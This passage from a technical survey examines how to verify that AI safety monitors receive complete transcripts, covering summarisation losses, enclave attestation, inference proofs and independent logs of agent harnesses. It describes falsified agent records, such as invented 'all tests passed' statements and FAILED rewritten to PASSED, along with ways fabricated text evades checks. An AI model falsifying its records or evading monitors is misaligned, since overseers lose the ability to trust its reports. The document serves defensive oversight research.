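The exact checks missed ten of the 120 faulty runs. In all ten, compaction had dropped a constraint without dropping any identifier. With the model-based checks, the system missed two. The exact checks took a median of 82 microseconds per compaction.

These percentages probably overstate how well the system would work in practice, because the researchers planted the kinds of faults their records were designed to reveal. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how many real constraint losses the model-based check would find, or what it would cost. The design also assumes nobody has tampered with the harness. Still, the comparison with ordinary logs is useful, since a log of tool calls has no place to record what a summary left out. A monitoring team could treat its own preprocessing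 as a ninth transfer and log it the same way, although the paper does not test this.

### Does a correct verdict survive?

Shortening a transcript exactly as described can still remove information the monitor needed. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured how often this happens. Their November study examines models that judge agent runs, so it applies directly to monitors.

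In one study, researchers took 2,203 test cases from four benchmarks and gave seven models the same runs in full and in shortened forms. One form replaced several smaller steps with a single high-level action. Another hid the work that an agent had delegated and showed only the result. The third replaced an earlier part of the history with a marker. The researchers then counted how many of the verdicts that were correct on the full runs became wrong or disappeared on the shortened ones.

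31.0% of the correct verdicts failed when steps were combined, 30.9% when work was delegated, and 20.3% when history was missing. For the missing history, the researchers used a marker instead of a written summary, so the cut was visible. A fluent summary with the same gap might mislead a model more, or it might preserve enough to help.

The instructions strongly affected how models failed. When steps were combined, models that simply gave a verdict were wrong in 15.8% of cases and gave no usable verdict in 0.7%. Models that first had to assess whether the evidence was sufficient were wrong in 10.6% and gave no verdict in 24.0%. The two groups started from somewhat different sets of correct verdicts, so the comparison is approximate. For monitoring, a missing verdict is usually better than a wrong one, because the team can respond by sending more of the transcript, but if this happens in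 a quarter of runs, the team will need to automate that response.

Sending the missing text usually worked. When Sheshanarayana and Goli restored what they had hidden, 85.5% of the failed verdicts became correct again, while 5.2% of those that had survived the shortening went wrong. A smaller test, with two models and two benchmarks, shows how much of the original the team needs to restore:

| What the model received after a failure | Failed verdicts that became correct |
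|---|---|
| The same shortened text again | 22.5–33.1% |
| The names and order of the hidden actions | 34.0–53.9% |
| The exact hidden text | 73.6–82.5% |

The first row suggests that some of the failures were ordinary variation in the models' answers and had little to do with the missing text. The gap between the other two rows is a good reason to keep the originals. The team can use a coverage list to see which messages to restore, but not to recover their contents. Nagarajan and colleagues also advise organizations to keep the raw transcripts after writing records from them, because a fact missing from a record is missing from every later check.

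The failure rates also leave out wrong verdicts that shortening corrected, because they start from verdicts that were correct on the full run. Anthropic's classifier did better overall with less text, but it could still have a high failure rate on this measure. A team choosing how to shorten transcripts should run its monitor on full and shortened versions of the same labeled transcripts and count the verdicts that changed in each direction.

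## What does an attested preprocessing pipeline prove?

If an auditor reruns the approved filter on a stored transcript and gets the recorded hash, the match shows what that filter produces, but not that the company used it at the time. Remote attestation provides some evidence that it did, because the machine's hardware signs a statement about which program it loaded.

The program runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which the processor isolates from all other software on the machine. The processor also encrypts the enclave's memory, so the operating system and the machine's operator normally can't read or change it. Phones use the technology to protect cryptographic keys, and cloud providers sell it as "confidential computing".

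### How remote attestation works

Suppose a company says that version 14 of its preprocessing program prepares its monitor inputs. An outside auditor can check this as follows:

1. The company publishes the program's code, and someone adds the hash of version 14 to a list of approved versions.
2. The machine loads the program into an enclave, and the hardware hashes what it has loaded. This hash is the measurement.
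3. The auditor sends a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The hardware signs the measurement together with the challenge, using a key that the operator can't extract.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the hardware maker's certificates, confirms the challenge and looks for the measurement on the list.

A valid signature shows that the statement came from genuine hardware. The challenge keeps the company from reusing a statement from a day when it did run version 14. If an engineer had added a line that skips tool outputs, the measurement would no longer be on the list. Because the code is public, the auditor can also build the program and compute the expected measurement.

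These steps identify a program but not the data it handled. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that connects the two to prove that an agent's response passed through a particular safety filter. The program in the enclave adds a hash of the user's input and the agent's response to each statement before the hardware signs it. The checks caught every change when the researchers altered a line of the filter's code (10 trials), a random byte of the statement (100 trials) and the response (100 trials).

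The measurement covers only what the machine loads at the start. In this system, the developer's private agent enters the enclave later and is deliberately left out of the measurement to keep it secret. This could mislead a monitoring team if a preprocessing program read its length limit from a settings file after launch, because the measurement would be the same with a limit of 800 characters as with no limit. The attestation can prove which limit was used only if the settings are in the measured code or the signed record includes their hash.

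### A signed bundle for each judgment

The most relevant complete design comes from research funding. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency keeps its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor proposals to them, but an applicant who appeals should be able to find out whether the model evaluated the proposal as submitted. One of the threats is "input silencing", in which the model receives the file without content that would have lowered the score. A monitor that receives a build log without its password line has much the same problem.

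The design handles a proposal in six steps:

1. Software outside the enclave hashes the submitted file, such as a PDF.
2. The software removes metadata, comments, hidden layers and anything else a human reader wouldn't see, then hashes the cleaned text. It logs both hashes and describes anything suspicious in a separate report.
3. The enclave receives the cleaned text and checks its hash against the log.
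4. The enclave joins the system prompt, the scoring rules and the cleaned text into the full model input, and hashes it.
5. The model writes its scores and reasons, and the enclave hashes them.
6. The enclave signs the four hashes together with the output, the measurement, the hardware's statement and a trusted timestamp.

Bicakci calls the result an attested evaluation bundle. The enclave creates its own signing key when it starts, and the hardware's statement certifies that key, which ties every bundle to one particular launch. Each part has a counterpart in monitoring:

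| Part of the bundle | In grant evaluation | In monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the original | The file the applicant submitted | The stored transcript |
| Hash of the cleaned text | The visible text and its sections | The transcript after preprocessing |
| Hash of the full model input | Prompt, scoring rules and cleaned text | The monitor input |
| Output and its hash | Scores and reasons | The verdict and its explanation |
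| Measurement | Model, scoring rules, prompt and software | Monitor model, its prompt and software |
| Timestamp | Time of the evaluation | Time of the judgment |

This is similar to the input record described earlier, except that the company's ordinary software can't write it alone. An employee who later wanted to change "no concern" to "concern" would need the enclave's signature on the new version.

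Bicakci lists five checks that anyone with the bundle, the approved list and the hardware maker's certificates can run. The signature must trace back to the hardware maker, the measurement must be on the approved list, the output must match its hash, the hash of the original must match the file the agency holds, and the timestamp must come from a trusted authority and predate the dispute. None of these checks compares the original with the cleaned text.

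If a proposal admits on page 7 that an earlier trial failed, and the cleaning software drops that page, the bundle would still contain correct hashes of the full file and of the shortened text. The hashes would differ, but they always do because cleaning changes the file. All five checks would pass. Bicakci argues that nobody could omit content silently without breaking the hash function or compromising the logging system, since an auditor can verify that the cleaning followed the rules. That holds only if an auditor actually reruns the cleaning on the original file.

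An applicant has a copy of the proposal and a reason to complain, but usually only the company has a copy of a transcript, which may contain customer data or private code that outsiders aren't allowed to read. This makes the rerun hardest to arrange when it would be most useful.

### Moving the preprocessing inside the enclave

If the cleaning step ran inside the enclave, the enclave would receive the original file, hash it, clean it, hash the result and sign a statement linking the two hashes. An outsider could then confirm, without reading either text, that approved code turned a transcript with the first hash into a monitor input with the second. In the example, the outsider could check whether the program that dropped page 7 was on the approved list. If it was, its code would show why the page disappeared.

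The drawback is that someone has to inspect and trust all the code in the enclave. Software that reads PDFs and Word documents is large, and a flaw in it could let a malicious file interfere with the rest of the enclave. Most transcripts are structured text, so the code that reads them can be much smaller. Updates are more of a nuisance, because each change to a filter produces a new measurement that has to go on the list before anyone outside will accept it.

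A summarizer is harder to attest usefully. If the enclave ran the model that writes the summary, the signature would show which model summarized which text, but not whether the summary kept the password line. Bicakci considers using a second model to find hidden instructions during cleaning but leaves open who would attest that model.

### Approved code can still lose text

Moving the preprocessing inside the attested environment doesn't prevent truncation. Suppose the approved program cuts every message at 800 characters, as the digest in Im's customer-service experiment did. The hardware's measurement of the program is still on the approved list, and every shortened input has a valid signature. Attestation shows that the approved program ran, but not that the monitor received the full messages.

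Attestation does make such a fault easier to trace. Once someone notices the 800-character cut, the company can search its records for that pipeline version's measurement and find every verdict that depended on it. Without attestation, the company would have to rely on its own account of which version ran when.

The enclave could sign a finding about the text as well as the name of the program. The code could count the messages, build the coverage list and include both in the signed record. An auditor could then see from the signed list that message 700 was unaccounted for, without having to read the code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) applies a related idea to agents on shared supercomputers. Besides checking what code was present, its system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from its authorized job.

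Like the earlier checks, attestation can't show that the transcript was complete when it arrived. Putting more of the agent's own software in the enclave can reduce this problem. Jin and colleagues wrap the whole agent, so that all of its inputs and outputs, including any tool calls, pass through the measured program. A harness in that position could hash each tool result before shortening it, but a log cut on the machine that ran the command would still reach the harness incomplete. The researchers also warn that an agent able to run arbitrary commands inside the enclave could bypass the filter. A coding agent's shell should therefore run outside the enclave.

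### What the prototypes measured

Bicakci's paper presents a design without measurements, but other researchers have built parts of such a system. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an auditor to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the model's owner the test questions. Both parties send encrypted material to an enclave, which runs the test and publishes a signed score. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

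The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclave had no access to a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models, and its limited memory required a compressed version of the model. The table compares this setup with the same compressed model outside the enclave and an uncompressed version on a GPU. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

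| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Doing without a GPU raised the cost far more, and together these made the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. At these prices, a 415,000-token monitor input would cost about $24 in the enclave and 50 cents on the GPU. At the measured speed, the enclave would take about 63 hours to read it. Models usually read faster than they write, but this prototype would still be far too slow for long transcripts. The enclave made little difference to accuracy, and most of the loss probably came from compressing the model.

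In *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), an auditor model in the enclave investigates a private codebase instead of running a fixed test. An outsider asks questions about the code, and the model reads and searches the files to answer them. It may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so that the outsider learns very little about the code itself. Before the audit, the owner hands over a list with the hash of every file. If a file no longer matches its hash, the audit stops. A hash chain records every request the model makes and every reply it gets.

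Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, with five broad questions about each. The audits took 20 to 85 minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for the model. When the outsider's software received the wrong paper, it correctly reported in all 21 cases that the code didn't implement that paper and hadn't produced its results.

The other three questions were only about the code, such as whether it seemed complete, so the choice of paper should not have affected the answers. However, 18 of those 63 answers changed. As a further check, Rowstron gave a coding tool, Gemini CLI, full access to the same material. Its output contradicted 11 of the 105 original answers or the reasons for them. In one case, the audit had accepted a codebase as complete although, according to Gemini CLI, its source files were empty skeletons. A signature on such an answer shows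 that the approved system gave it, but the same system might give a different answer on another run.

These results concern the model's judgment, not the protection an enclave provides. Rowstron's processor didn't support the necessary hardware feature, so he emulated both the enclave and its attestation. The log of file requests is probably the most useful part for monitoring. If a monitor read a long transcript in pieces through a tool, a similar log would show which messages it had never opened.

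Jin and colleagues' system is the closest to an attested monitor, and it ran in a real enclave. Generating and filtering responses took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave than outside it, and each signed statement added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small one that would have been enough without the enclave, because the enclave keeps all its software in memory. This would be a minor expense for a company that already pays for a large model to read every transcript.

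Llama Guard 3, one of the filters tested, recognized only 54% of the unsafe examples. An unsafe response that it missed would still have come with valid proof that the filter ran. The researchers therefore warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety, and a monitoring company should give its customers the same warning.

### When the monitor runs outside the enclave

In both Rowstron's tests and those of Jin and colleagues, the model ran on an outside company's servers behind an ordinary API. The code in the enclave prepared a request and sent it over the internet. Attestation can show which request the code sent, and an encrypted connection with a fixed certificate can show that the request went to the right company. Neither controls what the company does with the request after receiving it.

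A signed hash is therefore no better than an ordinary one at revealing a cut by OpenAI's "auto" setting. The setting would be part of the attested request, though, so an auditor would at least know that the monitoring code had permitted such a cut.

The better solution is to run the monitor in an enclave too. This was hard when Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype, but several GPUs now support it. Google Cloud sells confidential machines with GPUs, and Phala's *Gemma 4 31B* (2026) lists an open model that runs in a GPU enclave and returns signed receipts with hashes. At 15 cents per million input tokens, a 200,000-token monitor input would cost three cents. The preprocessing would have to split the 415,000-token input because it exceeds the model's window of about 262,000 tokens.

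A company that wants a closed frontier model as its monitor has fewer options. Rowstron expects providers to offer such models in enclaves soon. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an overview by the Italian technology company noze, Anthropic published a design for this in June 2025 but called it an early sketch.

Even when the model runs inside the enclave, the hash in Bicakci's design could cover more text than the model processed. The enclave hashes the full input before the model starts, and the software that runs the model could then drop tokens that don't fit its window, much as Ollama can with its default settings. Since that software is part of the measurement, an auditor can check its code and settings to find out whether this is possible, which an ordinary API doesn't allow.

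### Proofs that don't rely on trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof offers similar evidence without an enclave. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds it to one set of model weights. For each answer, it computes a proof that a model with those weights produced this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds, without learning anything about the weights. If the proof covers the hash of the monitor input, the provider can't drop part of the text undetected before the model processes it.

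The proof is slow to produce because the prover has to express the whole computation as equations over whole numbers and account for every intermediate value. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) timed zkLLM, an openly available system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving a single layer for a 2,048-token input took 47.8 seconds, so all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes.

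Newer systems are much faster. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype from November that produces proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. On one GPU, the prototype handles about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. If the prototype could maintain 110 tokens per second on long inputs, a 415,000-token input would take a little over an hour, but proofs tend to need more work per token as the input grows.

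The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters, but noze points out that the system also has a length limit, accepting at most 16,000 tokens at a time. The 412,000-token transcript would need at least 26 separate proofs.

ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* suggests a use close to monitoring, in which a company could prove that a frontier cybersecurity model, and not a weaker version, had reviewed its code. But Xia and colleagues point out that a provider could choose weights that make a large model compute the same thing as a much smaller one, and a proof of this type would still be valid. The provider therefore has to commit to weights that someone has tested.

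FlashProve includes a proof, written in the proof assistant Lean, that its protocol is sound. It does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand. Mathematical proof reduces the amount of code that people must trust, but here they still have to read some of it.

#### Checking only some requests

A provider can avoid most of the computation needed for a full proof by proving only part of its work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals only those along a path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. The partial proof is larger than zkLLM's, at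 about 3.4 megabytes, and leaves most of the model's computation unchecked.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) verifies a few requests thoroughly instead of checking every request lightly. A language model scores the candidate tokens before it picks one. The provider records these scores for each answer and sends the customer a hash that commits to them. If an auditor selects the request, a verified program reruns it at higher precision, using the same token choices, and measures how far the scores differ. Small differences are normal on GPUs, but a cheaper model produces large ones.

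The method caught between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller substitute model. When the provider ran the right model at lower precision, the method caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers. Guo and colleagues argue that even a low detection rate is enough to catch a provider that cheats often. If 10% of answers are bad and an audit has a 1% chance of recognizing a bad answer, about 3,000 random audits give a 95% chance of catching the provider.

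| Method | Added cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU | About 20% | Guo and colleagues |
| zkLLM, one layer of a model | 249 to 341 times the normal computing time | Xia and colleagues |
| FlashProve, whole model | 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time | Help Net Security |
| IMMACULATE, every request | About 1% of throughput or less | Guo and colleagues |
| IMMACULATE, each audited request | 400 to 900 times the normal running time | Guo and colleagues |

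For a company that monitors every agent run, only the enclave and IMMACULATE currently have low enough overhead for routine use. IMMACULATE keeps its overhead low by leaving nearly all requests unchecked, so it is poorly suited to investigating one run. A team could request an audit of a verdict it doubts, but only while the provider still has the recorded scores.

The researchers tested for substitute models and lower precision, not for shortened inputs. If the provider cut the input and the audit used the full version, the scores would probably differ a great deal after a large cut, but the loss of one tool call might change very few of them. The prototype ran its verified reruns in an enclave, so it too depends on trusted hardware, though a zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the enclave.

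### Who must be trusted?

Every attestation depends on the hardware maker, because auditors use the maker's certificates to decide which signatures to accept. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon both operates the cloud and vouches for the enclaves in it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each outsider can choose which signature to trust. But this puts the confidential data in several enclaves, and a weakness in any one could expose it.

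Researchers continue to find such weaknesses, and makers can fix some of them with updates. Measurements can include system software versions, so an auditor can refuse statements from machines with known flaws. Makers do not claim to prevent every attack. Nvidia's description of its H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze. A cloud customer may reasonably accept that risk, but it is more serious if the company under audit owns the machine and controls the room it is in.

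The list of approved versions gets less attention than the hardware, but a company could misuse it more easily. An enclave can't determine whether a program is any good, so someone has to read version 14, notice that it cuts messages at 800 characters, and decide whether that is acceptable. They also have to remove old versions found to be faulty, because a faulty program will pass every check as long as its measurement stays on the list.

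Bicakci acknowledges a conflict of interest if the agency that uses the system also keeps the list, and would prefer that a regulator, a standards body or a group of several organizations keep it. In practice, companies sometimes check themselves. A Google document on its Private AI Compute service, quoted by noze, says machines receive their credentials after a check against "internal reference values". The check protects Google from a tampered machine but gives an outsider no independent reason to trust the values.

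A common format would make lists and statements easier to compare. In August, OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, announced a format called TRACE with partners including AMD and Intel. A TRACE record states which software ran, which policies governed it and which tools an agent used, and is meant to work across cloud providers. TRACE doesn't determine who decides which software to approve.

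Bicakci would also put the list in a public log that nobody can change retroactively. If a company kept its own list, it could still approve a version that drops all tool outputs, and every verdict from then on would pass the checks. The log would show when the company approved that version, so the company couldn't backdate the approval.

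## Who must write a record before it counts as evidence?

The code that prepares a monitor's input usually also writes the record of that input. If a bug cuts a 412,000-token transcript to 200,000 tokens before the code computes any hash, the record will contain a correct hash of the shortened text, and the chain linking it to earlier records will be intact. An intact log proves only that nobody has changed it since it was written, so it may have been incomplete or false from the start.

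In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this problem is for the records that agent harnesses write. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct doesn't prove what it did. A transcript is hearsay in this sense if the only evidence for it comes from the harness.

### What harnesses record about themselves

The researchers first examined sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A language model read the code and had to quote the file and line behind every judgment. It found that none of the sixteen keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three keep a log to which the harness only adds entries, and one of these includes a checksum computed by the harness itself. The other thirteen have no such log. A model from a second company also found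 no checkable record. The two models disagreed only about whether aider, a coding tool, deserved partial credit, and people who rechecked that case decided it didn't. The other fifteen verdicts are based on the models' reading of the code.

A hash chain is one of the easiest protections a framework could add. To test this protection, Dai and colleagues added one to aider and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a statement the model never wrote, saying that every test had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

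Records can also be unintentionally incomplete. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. The researchers ran the released version 28 times with GPT-5.5, and 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls the model had made. In all, 37 of 412 calls were missing.

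SWE-agent never ran the rejected calls, so the records are missing attempts rather than completed actions. Those attempts still matter for monitoring. If one of three rejected calls had tried to delete a database, the monitor would receive an orderly transcript with no sign of the attempt. Such gaps were rare in the other harnesses. Of 365 unaltered records the researchers checked, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

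### Can a careful reader tell?

A monitor also reads these records, so it matters whether careful reading can expose a false one. Dai and colleagues took 115 records and altered each in one place, by removing, changing or inventing an entry. They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5 did little better than chance at picking the altered version when comparing the two side by side. Then they showed each version separately to three models and a group of people.

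| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Claude performed best, detecting about half of the alterations and rarely flagging a genuine record. Gemini detected more, but only by flagging two in five genuine records as altered.

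Missing text was especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records that were missing a reply and 5 of the 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected more of the faithful records than of the incomplete ones. The invented statement about passing tests was easier to notice, and Claude flagged it all 14 times. But when they asked only what had happened in the run, which is closer to a monitor's usual task, Claude quoted the statement as the agent's own report every time.

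The same models correctly identified the software fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overstated the share of their citations that were corroborated, meaning supported by more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An accurate, well-argued verdict about a run is therefore weak evidence that its transcript is complete.

### Comparing two accounts

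Every harness has to call its model and act on a machine. Dai and colleagues recorded both activities. A proxy, a program that all traffic to the model had to pass through, logged every request and reply. A separate process logged every program that started and every file that changed. The researchers call the combined log a ledger and the party that keeps it a second writer.

A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions:

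1. From the ledger to the record: an entry that only the ledger contains is an omission, such as a tool call that SWE-agent dropped.
2. From the record to the ledger: an entry that only the record contains is an invention or a rewrite, such as aider's statement that every test had passed. The researchers call this the reverse check.

The two checks found every falsehood in aider's 28 false records. The other tests were closer to the situation of an auditor, who has a single unfamiliar record and no original to compare it with.

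| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 or 37 of 115, depending on the exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two harnesses added later, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, all of them SWE-agent records that really lacked tool calls. The figure of 52 needs a small caveat, because the preregistered script couldn't read one harness's database export properly and found only 3 of its 8 omissions. It found all 8 after the researchers decoded the export.

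The results depend on comparing the ledger with the record mechanically. When the researchers instead gave both to the model readers, the share of faults the readers identified barely changed on the main set of runs. The mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, plus a short rule for splitting each record format into entries. The ledger needs to store only slightly more data than the record, but the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much space.

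### False alarms and exemptions

The number of false alarms ranges from 1 to 37 depending on what the reverse check exempts. Choosing the exemptions is difficult because a harness legitimately writes some text that never passes through the proxy. The most common example is the last tool output of a run, which the harness saves but doesn't send back to the model. Without an exemption, the check flags this output as invented.

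Dai and colleagues named three kinds of exemption before they read the held-out records. With only those, the check wrongly flagged 37 of 115 genuine records (32%). After reading the records, they extended the last-output exemption from one harness to three and made other additions, which left one false alarm. The added exemptions are reasonable, but anyone can reduce false alarms by adjusting the rules to the test data, and the researchers concede that this figure isn't a clean measurement.

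The GPT-5.5 test was meant to be conclusive, so the researchers committed all the rules before the first run. This makes its zero false alarms on 84 records much better evidence. Rules too lax to flag anything would also have produced no false alarms, so the researchers compared 199 genuine records with the ledger of a different run, and the check flagged all 199.

Exemptions also let some rewrites go undetected. In the GPT-5.5 test, the checks missed only one rewrite, which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a final tool output that the rules exempted. A team applying the method to a new harness should expect many false alarms at first and should review what each exemption could hide.

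### What the ledger misses

A harness could give its model the same false information that it writes in the record. The proxy would then log the false information too, and its log would match the record. The researchers created this case by changing failed test results to passes before either the model or the record received them. The log of programs contained each test's real exit code, so it exposed all 11 false results. It raised no alarms on 14 runs with unaltered results.

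However, that log holds only the exit code, not what the program printed. The reverse check also skips the prompts that the harness writes, because no independent record shows where they came from. A model with access to the rules could get fabricated text past the original check by repeating a genuine passage, and this worked in all 35 attempts. A repaired version let each ledger entry match only one passage of agent text. It stopped all 50 attempts in a second round but also flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from one harness.

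The scale was also modest, with five harnesses, fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, and one operator. Transcripts with hundreds of thousands of tokens may cause problems that didn't arise here.

The researchers also had to trust whoever ran the ledger, except where another party had a copy. For the 84 runs, they retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the checks gave the same findings with either source. For the two harnesses added later, which receive the model's replies as a stream, the provider returned only 426 of 584 copies. Those also matched, but the researchers had no outside copy of the other 158 calls.

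### Why a signed log can't prove completeness

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) explains why better signatures would not have helped. The argument applies to claims about everything an agent did, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao assumes that the audited company may omit actions from its log but never invents them, and that independent record-keepers are accurate.

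A company's log may show that an agent sent two emails in a month and that a person approved both. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval, which the company left out of the log. The log would be identical in both cases, including its signatures and hashes, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on whether a person approved every email. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

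Depositing the log's hashes with an outsider doesn't change this, because the deposit covers only the entries the company submitted. The aider experiment shows that it is generous to assume companies never invent entries. Without that assumption, a company's own log would be even weaker evidence.

The proof exposes a gap in a common way of rating logs. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier framework from the same group, grades a record's integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A log could reach the top level and still lack the third email. Zhao therefore treats completeness as a separate condition, and meeting it requires a record that the audited party doesn't write.

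Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. In Zhao's worked example, a firm's mail gateway logs an email to a press address, and the server that issues approvals has a complete log with no approval for it. That email alone contradicts the claim, even if half of the other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor would need evidence that the records cover every email in the period and that each one had an approval.

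The example also shows when the records don't justify an accusation. If the approval log for an hour is lost, an email from that hour with no matching approval may or may not have been approved. In another variation, the agent's signed log lists three emails and the gateway shows four. The fourth proves that the agent's log omits an email sent from the account, but not that the agent sent it, since a person could have used the same account.

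Zhao invented these records for teaching and has not tested the method. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. For example, a complete gateway log supports the claim only if no email can leave by another route.

### Second writers for a monitor

Neither study examined what monitors receive, but both methods seem to apply to them too. The first step would be replacing a vague claim, such as "the monitor gets the full conversation", with one that somebody could check. Zhao requires the claim to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who wrote them, and the rule for deciding. For a monitor, the claim might be "For every run of the coding agent in November, the monitor received every message that filter 14 keeps." Five records could be evidence for or against this claim.

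| Record | Writer | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent traffic log | Proxy in front of the agent's model | Which runs took place, and what the agent's model received and wrote |
| Stored transcript | Harness | The text that preprocessing started from |
| Input record | Monitoring code | The text that the code was supposed to send |
| Monitor traffic log | Proxy in front of the monitor | The text that was actually sent |
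| Stored request | Monitor's provider | The text that arrived |

The two-way comparison would work much as it does in *Hearsay*. If the proxy has a request with no matching input record, the monitor made a judgment that nobody logged. If an input record has no matching request, the monitor never received the text. If both exist but their hashes differ, something changed the text after the code hashed it. That change can't be detected from the input record alone.

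Checking a monitor request should be easier in one respect than checking a harness's record, which mixes text from several sources and so needs exemptions in the comparison. The request is a single block of text, and a team that knows the preprocessing rules can calculate exactly what it should contain, so any difference would need an explanation.

Here too, one trimmed request is enough to refute the claim about November, but even a thousand complete requests don't support it unless they cover every run. The proxy in front of the monitor can't show which runs are missing because it logs only the requests it receives. The list of runs has to come from elsewhere, such as the traffic between the agent and its own model. Otherwise, steps that never reached the monitor, like the 228 in *Telling FIBS*, would go unrecorded.

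Even with all five records, no one could recover the password line in the build example, because the harness cut it before either proxy could log it.

The customer can't edit the provider's stored request, which makes it useful evidence, but the customer does control whether it exists. OpenAI's *Get chat completion* says a stored completion can be retrieved only if the caller set the "store" option to true in the request. The account holder can also delete stored completions, according to MetaCPAN's *OpenAPI::Client::OpenAI::Path::chat completions completion id*, the documentation of a Perl library for the service. A missing copy therefore proves very little. A matching copy is strong evidence of what arrived, but the provider may have shortened the input before the model processed it, so the token count is still worth checking.

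### When the second writer isn't independent

A second log helps only to the extent that its writer is independent of the first log's writer. If the same engineers run the monitoring code and the proxy, comparing the logs will catch many bugs, but an engineer who wanted to hide a cut to the transcript could change both logs. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own ledger, which they describe as a consistency check under the operator's control when no outside copy exists.

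*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, acknowledges the same weakness. One administrator controls both the system's log and the program that verifies it, and could delete the latest entries without breaking the chain.

How separate the writer must be is a matter of judgment. Zhao's proof treats a mail gateway run by another team in the same firm as independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, are stricter. They grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could have falsified it without detection:

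| Grade | Type of record |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Unsigned logs that a provider controls |
| 2 | Signed records whose hashes an outside party has witnessed |
| 3 | Records that also come from attested code |

An audit's grade is the lowest grade of any record its conclusion depends on. By this standard, the 708 provider copies would get only a 1, because the provider could have rewritten them. That seems too harsh for a customer who buys a monitor model from an unrelated company, which has little reason to falsify requests on the customer's behalf. It is fair for a developer such as OpenAI, which monitors its own coding agents with its own model, because the harness, the monitoring code and the provider's copy then all belong to the company making the claim. TokenProv's signed receipts have the same weakness.

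Two programs that write records can also have the same fault even if they have different owners. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a checking program that reads data through the same connector as the system it checks will inherit the connector's errors. They cite a verification service that observed 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the response. In 74 of those cases, the response stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the service's own reading limit. A hash of such a response is correct, but it covers only the beginning. If a proxy in front of a monitor had a similar limit, it could log only half of a request and make a complete input look truncated.

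The proposed remedy is to attach three facts to every important record: whether the observation finished, which set of items it came from, and what was left out and why. For a proxy log, that means noting any size limit and any traffic that bypasses the proxy. If a record lacks these facts, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part that was observed.

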